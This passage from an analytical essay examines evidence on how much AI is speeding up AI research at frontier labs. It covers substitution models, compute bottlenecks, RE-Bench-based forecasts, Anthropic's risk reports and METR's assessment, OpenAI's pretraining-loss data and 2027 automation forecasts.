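With σ = 0, the equations have no solution. Even if coding took no time, a researcher who used to spend half her week on it could do twice as much other work. Code would be useful only in proportion to that work, so she would want at most twice as much code. Kwa therefore treats the eightfold rise as evidence against a strict bottleneck. He also rules out values of σ much below 0.5, which would mean that Anthropic's staff code more than 23 times as fast and spend less than 17% of their time doing it.

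Some readers of the post reasoned in the opposite direction. Someone who is confident that ideas and judgement limit research can conclude that the engineers merge four times as much code as research can use, and that the uplift is at most 2x. The second step of the derivation rules this out by assuming that researchers allocate their time perfectly and so never write surplus code. In practice, they might write it because working with agents is fun or because merged lines are easy to count. Readers also pointed out that much of the code goes into products such as Claude Code, where it can be well worth writing for commercial reasons but contribute little to the next model.

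Kwa addresses several of these problems. One version of the model assumes that AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, which lowers the uplift to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may also write longer code than necessary. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the true increase in code is 4.4x and the uplift in this version is about 2x. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half the remaining increase might have very low value. Those estimates leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code and an uplift of about 1.6x.

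Two considerations support a higher estimate. Merged code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the following quarter. AI was already writing most of the code before that jump, so a switch from concise human code to wordy AI code can't explain much of the rise. And if AI also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas estimate rises to 3.2x. Kwa settles on about 2.5x. Rush agrees that 2x is plausible but thinks Kwa reads too much into a single metric. Rush's caution seems right, because much of the dispute concerns the value of code that no outsider has seen.

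### Compute for experiments

Even a correct figure for researcher uplift would overstate how much faster the whole lab goes, because faster coding doesn't supply chips for experiments. Redwood Research uses a rough formula in which both inputs count relative to today:

pace of algorithmic progress = labour speed^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

It also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. The table below applies both steps to the uplift estimates above, with compute held fixed.

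| Source of the estimate | Researcher uplift | Algorithmic progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess | 1.55x | 1.27x | 1.18x |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5x | 1.66x | 1.44x |
| Cobb-Douglas with eight times the code | 2.83x | 1.77x | 1.51x |
| Anthropic's poll | 4x | 2.15x | 1.75x |

So a lab that produces eight times as much code progresses about one and a half times as fast, even if each line is as useful as before.

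The exponents are guesses. Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, so a 4x uplift would speed up algorithmic progress by between 1.5x and 2.6x. Anthropic appears to expect even less from labour, estimating that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes. If that means an uplift of about 40x, the exponent on labour would be only about 0.2. Redwood doubts this and thinks an uplift of about 5x would be enough.

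Compute is also growing, by about threefold a year according to Kwa, which by the same formula multiplies research input by 1.6 each year (3^0.45). Research can therefore still speed up even though a shortage of chips limits what extra labour can add.

### Estimates of how far labour can replace compute

Redwood's formula is Cobb-Douglas, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ between labour and compute is lower, progress hits a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers the lab runs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the ceilings for a formula that weights the two inputs equally. The paper expresses substitutability with a different parameter, converted here to σ.

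| σ between labour and compute | Maximum pace with today's compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 0.67 | 4x |
| 0.71 | 6x |
| 0.83 | 32x |
| 0.91 | 1,024x |
| 1 | no limit |

These ceilings are lower than Tadepalli's for the same σ because people who no longer write code can move to other work but cannot substitute for chips.

Economists have estimated σ at about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI used that figure to argue that a shortage of compute would soon halt any acceleration that came from software alone. Estimates from factories may not apply to AI labs, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies buy much more compute per employee when chips become cheaper relative to wages, compute and labour are good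 substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which would mean that limited compute puts no ceiling on the acceleration.

They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Compute got cheaper, but those runs grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers couldn't do without them. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

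The analysis can't show which version is right. It has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. According to a later Epoch AI estimate, experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used 10%. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't distort the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

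### Getting more out of the same chips

Forethought argues that compute is less of a bottleneck than the manufacturing figure suggests. Researchers need informative experiments, and they can get more of them from the same chips by running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping the hopeless ones early. Suppose half of a lab's experiments are failures that a skilled observer could recognize a fifth of the way through. Stopping them at that point cuts the average compute per experiment by 40%, so the lab can run 1.67 times as many.

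Better algorithms also help, because a method that halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality lets the lab run twice as many experiments at that quality. Sceptics answer that the experiments that matter are those near the size of the largest runs, and that more efficient algorithms don't increase their number, since labs use the savings to make the largest runs better too. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. If a shortage of these experiments were a bottleneck, it argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

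This reply is strong against a strict bottleneck but weaker against a moderate one, because labs added many researchers over the same decade and might have progressed faster with more large experiments. Forethought does not dismiss the problem, and expects σ to be between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute hardly slows an acceleration at first but could slow it after AI labour has grown by several orders of magnitude.

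Agents that are good only at incremental work would provide some of these savings. An agent that makes experimental training code use 20% less compute lets the lab run 25% more experiments, which would speed up algorithmic progress by about 10% under Redwood's formula. But choosing which experiments to run, and which small results to trust at scale, takes research taste. Forethought's scenario assumes AI researchers with plenty of it. It cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one, and the median answer was six times. A forecast that relies on AI choosing better experiments to get more out of the same compute therefore can't also rely on the argument that AI doesn't need taste.

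### Chips for agents and for training

Besides experiments, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider the compute used to run agents and to train the next model. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It didn't give the share itself, so the agents may still take little compute away from experiments, but their share can't keep growing at that rate for long before they take much more.

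Tadepalli shows that even if AI can do nearly every task, automating more tasks with a fixed number of chips spreads the same AI labour more thinly, so agents must also use less compute. In his simulations, which leave out compute for experiments, this efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of cases. Progress keeps accelerating without more chips or people in 49% of cases.

Training compute can be a limit because the benefit of some new algorithms grows with scale, as the Transformer's did. Even if agents discovered such a method quickly, the lab would still have to build the computing clusters before it got most of the benefit. Some incremental work, such as kernel tuning, also has a low ceiling. By Amdahl's law again, when agents improve only one of two processes that a training run needs, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases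 to produce temporary growth spurts.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate what a lasting acceleration would require. In their model, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, so Anthropic's staff would have had to go from no uplift to about 9x over that period to average 15% per point. Even an increase to 4x would average only about 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), and an increase to Kwa's 2.5x would average about 6%. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the inputs are very uncertain and that the gain per point is probably rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold than the average suggests.

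In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who helped write the paper, said they did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Whitfill's conflicting estimates of σ and the shortage of data from labs support that position.

Labs could narrow the range with experiments on themselves. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), propose randomly assigning compute budgets to teams and comparing what the teams achieve. The drawback is that some teams would have to work with fewer chips than their managers think best. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less disruptive approach, in which a lab asks its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

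## What forecasts infer from these tests, and what has been observed

Since 2025, forecasters have tried to use scores on tests such as RE-Bench to predict when AI research will be automated. To do this, they estimate how long agents would take to master what the tests leave out. By November 2026, they could compare their estimates with data from inside two frontier labs.

### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

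The best-known attempt is part of AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when the leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extends METR's trend in the length of tasks that agents can complete. The other, called benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from RE-Bench:

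1. Predict when agents will saturate the benchmark. The forecasters set the bar at a score of 1.5, their estimate of the best human level, where 1 is the reference solution.
2. List the differences between the benchmark and an engineer's job at a lab, and estimate how many months it would take to overcome each one at the usual pace of progress.
3. Add up the months, then adjust the total for the help that AI gives to research and for slower growth in staff and computing power after 2028.

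The list has seven gaps. The last column of the table is an interpretation of the evidence from late 2026.

| Gap | What a lab needs beyond RE-Bench | How far agents had come |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Much longer tasks | They complete some tasks that take a skilled person several days |
| Engineering complexity | Work in very large codebases | Claude writes most of the code merged at Anthropic |
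| Feedback loops | Progress without a supplied test or score | They did badly on two unpublished research questions |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that affect one another | There is little public evidence |
| Specialization | Skills peculiar to frontier AI development | They are strong on kernels but solve only some of OpenAI's hard research bugs |
| Cost and speed | Cheaper and much faster work than people's | They are good value on small budgets, less so on large ones |
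| Other | An allowance for difficulties missing from the list | Poor judgement about which experiments to run may belong here |

AI 2027 contains three sets of estimates for these gaps. The medians in each set add up to between 30 and 75 months, or roughly four to eleven months per gap on average. These are months of progress from better software alone, with people doing all the research.

The forecasters expected agents to saturate RE-Bench in about 2026, which was close. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, passed 97% of its RE-Bench runs, though passing a run is a different standard from scoring 1.5. Counting from that month, 30 to 75 months would put the superhuman coder between August 2028 and May 2032. If AI had doubled the pace from the first day, the range would be May 2027 to spring 2029. The forecast therefore depends much more on the size of the gaps, and on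 how much AI speeds up closing them, than on when agents saturate RE-Bench.

Predicting the saturation date correctly is also no evidence that the gaps are the right size. The forecasters could predict that date by extending a curve of test scores, but they based the gaps on their judgement about skills that nobody had measured. It is hard to decide how much to allow for unknown difficulties because researchers have often discovered what a benchmark left out only after AI models had mastered it.

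The AI Futures Project later switched to a simulation, the AI Futures Model, in which automation feeds back into the pace of research and AI gradually acquires research taste. Other forecasters using similar tools got later dates. In February 2026, METR published a version by Thomas Kwa with only eight parameters, which predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

### Anthropic's saturated tests and its staff surveys

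Anthropic must answer a similar question for its own safety policy, because it has promised to watch for the point at which AI greatly accelerates its research. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not made public, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of staff who used the model.

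In May METR criticized the survey in particular. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, some of which had appeared only after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

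METR (2026) recounts a later survey in which Anthropic asked 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. Four of them (22%) thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffolding (the software around the model). With so small a sample, the true share of staff who think so could be anywhere from about 6% to 48%, even if the 18 were chosen at random. Redwood Research raised a more basic problem with the poll in which staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, asking Anthropic to publish the question and disclose how long people had spent answering it.

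METR's other objection in May was that Anthropic had concentrated on whether the model could fully automate research, when AI could greatly accelerate research before then. This matters for incremental work because a model that does only the routine part of the job can speed up research even if it fails every test of independent research.

According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by its next risk report, in August, and the company kept its rating for automated research at "low" with noticeably less conviction. A saturated test can't rule out a dangerous ability, so Anthropic had to rely more on direct estimates of its own pace.

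### A threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic's safety policy, as of July 2026, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

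Anthropic's public statements moved closer to this threshold over several months. Kwa notes that in the spring, its documentation for Mythos Preview described the overall speedup as "well short of" 2x. Its public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but admitted that a speedup above 2x seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

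In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

In early November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models.

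The policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic can meet the threshold with a forecast. This makes sense for a safety rule, since a warning that comes only after the fact is of little use. It also means that the announcement isn't independent evidence that AI had already doubled the pace. METR's own assessment is the best public source on that question.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

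From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

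METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's comparison, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
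| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| Values that would not surprise METR | Near 1.3x or near 3x |

The drop to 1.4x is the most awkward result. METR suggested that the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The choice of models also matters. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise an unchanged trend. Adding Anthropic's internal models makes that reading much harder to defend.

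METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the faster trend began.

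Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that confidential details could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version, notes that the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI are among the redacted parts. The redacted evidence may not settle the question either, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

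Press coverage tended to omit METR's main restriction, which limited the finding to well-specified tasks. AP (2026), for example, summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

### Coding agents or reasoning training

A rival explanation starts from an earlier speedup across the whole field. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Agents were too weak at the time to have caused this speedup, but it roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

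After METR's assessment appeared, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the trend by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about a factor of two. If agents had added a second doubling to the one from reasoning models, one might expect the frontier to be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI.

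This objection fits the public scores about as well as METR's explanation does, and it is consistent with METR's own view that non-AI factors played a part in late 2025. The two sides disagree about why the pace stayed high in 2026. OpenAI's faster trend lasted well beyond 2024 without much help from agents, so a lasting increase in slope doesn't have to come from automation. METR saw the data needed to test this objection, on reinforcement learning and on compute in each domain, but most readers have only METR's conclusion.

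### How much faster researchers would have to be

If METR is right about the cause, individual researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra works backwards from the pace in three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute and on how efficiently a lab uses it. If compute grows at its old rate, efficiency has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. To allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate, she uses 2 to 3.
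2. Finding efficiency gains takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4x to 9x.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. This brings the current requirement to perhaps 10x.

Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12x from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own figure. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because such self-reports have been too high before and her figure is very uncertain. Under Redwood Research's formula for the same relationship, an uplift of only about 3.7x is enough for AI to raise the overall pace to 1.7x. This is much lower than Cotra's figure because the formula has no equivalent of the third step and the target is slightly lower.

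A fourfold or tenfold uplift would mean that agents have taken over a large part of the job. Under Amdahl's law, a fourfold uplift requires AI to speed up at least 75% of a researcher's work, and a tenfold uplift requires at least 90%. If researchers can adjust their mix of tasks, as in Tadepalli's calibration, those minimum shares fall to about 42% and 59%. Starter-code tasks make up a much smaller share of Epoch AI's list of lab tasks, so an uplift of this size would have to come partly from debugging, monitoring and other work without a supplied score.

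### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The second set of internal data comes from OpenAI. On November 22, 2026, its chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which records how well the company's base models predict text before post-training. Pachocki proposed that developers compare such figures and use them in shared safety standards, and he judged this urgent enough to justify informing competitors.

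The record uses log-perplexity, which is the training loss measured on text the model has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick between two equally likely tokens. All the models were tested on the same text, a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. The usual relationship between loss and scale would have predicted a slowdown.

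Reasoning training happens after pre-training, so it can't explain this change. The record therefore gives some support to the idea that something beyond reinforcement learning sped up in 2026, although at a different company from the one METR studied.

But the sevenfold ratio depends on a very flat starting period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the figures barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

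In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) proposes an explanation that does not rely on AI assistance. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In this account, OpenAI solved its scaling problem, applied the improvements its researchers had accumulated, and then used computing power it had previously been unable to exploit. Gw presents this as the default explanation that alternatives must improve on, but does not claim to know that it is true.

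METR's two slopes give a rough estimate of how much difference the delay could make. They imply a fall of about 0.07 over the three and a quarter years before February 2026 and about 0.12 in the nine months after it, which averages 0.047 a year over the whole four years. The recent rate is still more than three times this average, but a lab that releases several years' work at once would produce such a jump. Results from a few more models would help to show whether a backlog or automation is the cause, because the faster fall would end once a backlog ran out but should continue if it is due to automation.

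There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI concedes that it used little text for the comparison, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the scores if nobody corrects for it. Since the test text is all code, a company that added more or better code to its training data would see a larger improvement on it than on other kinds of text.

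On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but sees drawbacks in using it to limit development. He stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Loss and benchmark indices therefore have opposite limitations.

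A third approach uses public records of discoveries instead of the labs' internal data. In an August 2026 note listed by METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined such records for signs that language models had raised the rate of discovery in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. A developer can't improve these records by tuning a model to a benchmark. But discoveries in mathematics or security can become more frequent because more people use AI, even if the labs build new models no faster. Of the three fields, only algorithms is close to the labs' own research.

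### Whether execution was the constraint

If METR is right about what caused the acceleration at Anthropic, it is evidence for the labs' claim about incremental work. People there still chose the research problems. If good ideas had been the only thing in short supply, easier coding and debugging would have changed the pace very little. The large increase suggests that there were already many worthwhile ideas that no one had been free to carry out.

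The gain is weaker evidence that the work was incremental. An agent that speeds up coding helps a researcher test new architectures as well as new settings for old ones. Neither an index of capabilities nor a loss curve can show which of these produced the gain, since four improvements of 1.2x raise efficiency about as much as one of 2x. The agents may also have supplied some of the judgement, for example by proposing better next steps in debugging, in which case execution alone doesn't explain the result.

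If reasoning training caused Anthropic's acceleration, then a single large idea doubled the pace at two companies in turn, which supports the view that rare ideas matter most. If OpenAI's loss fell because of a backlog, then two years of mostly ordinary human research added up to a very large gain. That would be good evidence that incremental work is important, but no evidence that agents accelerated it.

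The choice of measure probably also favours agents, because AECI consists of benchmarks, mostly tasks with checkable answers. Agents are best at raising scores, so a lab that uses them heavily will tend to improve fastest on whatever it can score, including the kinds of task in the index. The same lab could progress more slowly on open-ended work. In METR's November tests of judgement, models designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless, which gives some reason to think so.

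### Forecasts of automation in 2027

METR's assessment surprised most forecasters. In the spring, Todd had concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to greatly accelerate progress. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

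The AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate METR's findings into a 1.7x speedup due to AI, roughly the result of crediting AI with 80% of the increase from 1x to 1.9x. They put this five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

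Their main milestone is now a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November all of them expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

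| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software progress alone can sustain itself | Some time in 2027 |
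| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues infer how close automation is from the acceleration it seems to have caused already. None of these methods starts from the saturation of a benchmark and adds months for each gap, so they avoid guessing the size of each gap in advance, which was the weakest part of the 2025 method.

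The rows share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment as the largest single influence on their forecast. If the 1.4x from the analysis of all developers' models were correct, and AI caused 80% of the increase, the speedup due to AI would be only about 1.3x. The February 2027 date is especially fragile. Fewer than 40 of every 1,000 runs from the most aggressive forecast would have passed the filter, and those runs may share unusual assumptions that happen to produce a fast year. Also requiring a 1.2x speedup in May 2026 makes the predicted dates later. The forecasters say they have no firm explanation for why their model was wrong.

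Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a different position on the same day, November 10, in the essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They regard AI as a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving fast, but they think it will affect society only as fast as people and organizations change. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient. They accept that AI may automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence would follow.

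Much of this is compatible with the forecasts for 2027. Anthropic could hand most of its research to agents next year while hospitals, courts and factories took decades to adapt. The sharper conflict is over open-ended work. Kapoor and his co-authors see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on it and its results on tasks that are easy to verify, and the AI Futures dates depend on that chasm closing soon.

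The two sides even appear to disagree about the present. In the filtered runs that produce the February 2027 date, AI typically had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the poor judgement of the agents in the shadow evaluations. But those agents ran on older, public models, and Kapoor and his colleagues have never been able to test Anthropic's strongest models, which are internal.
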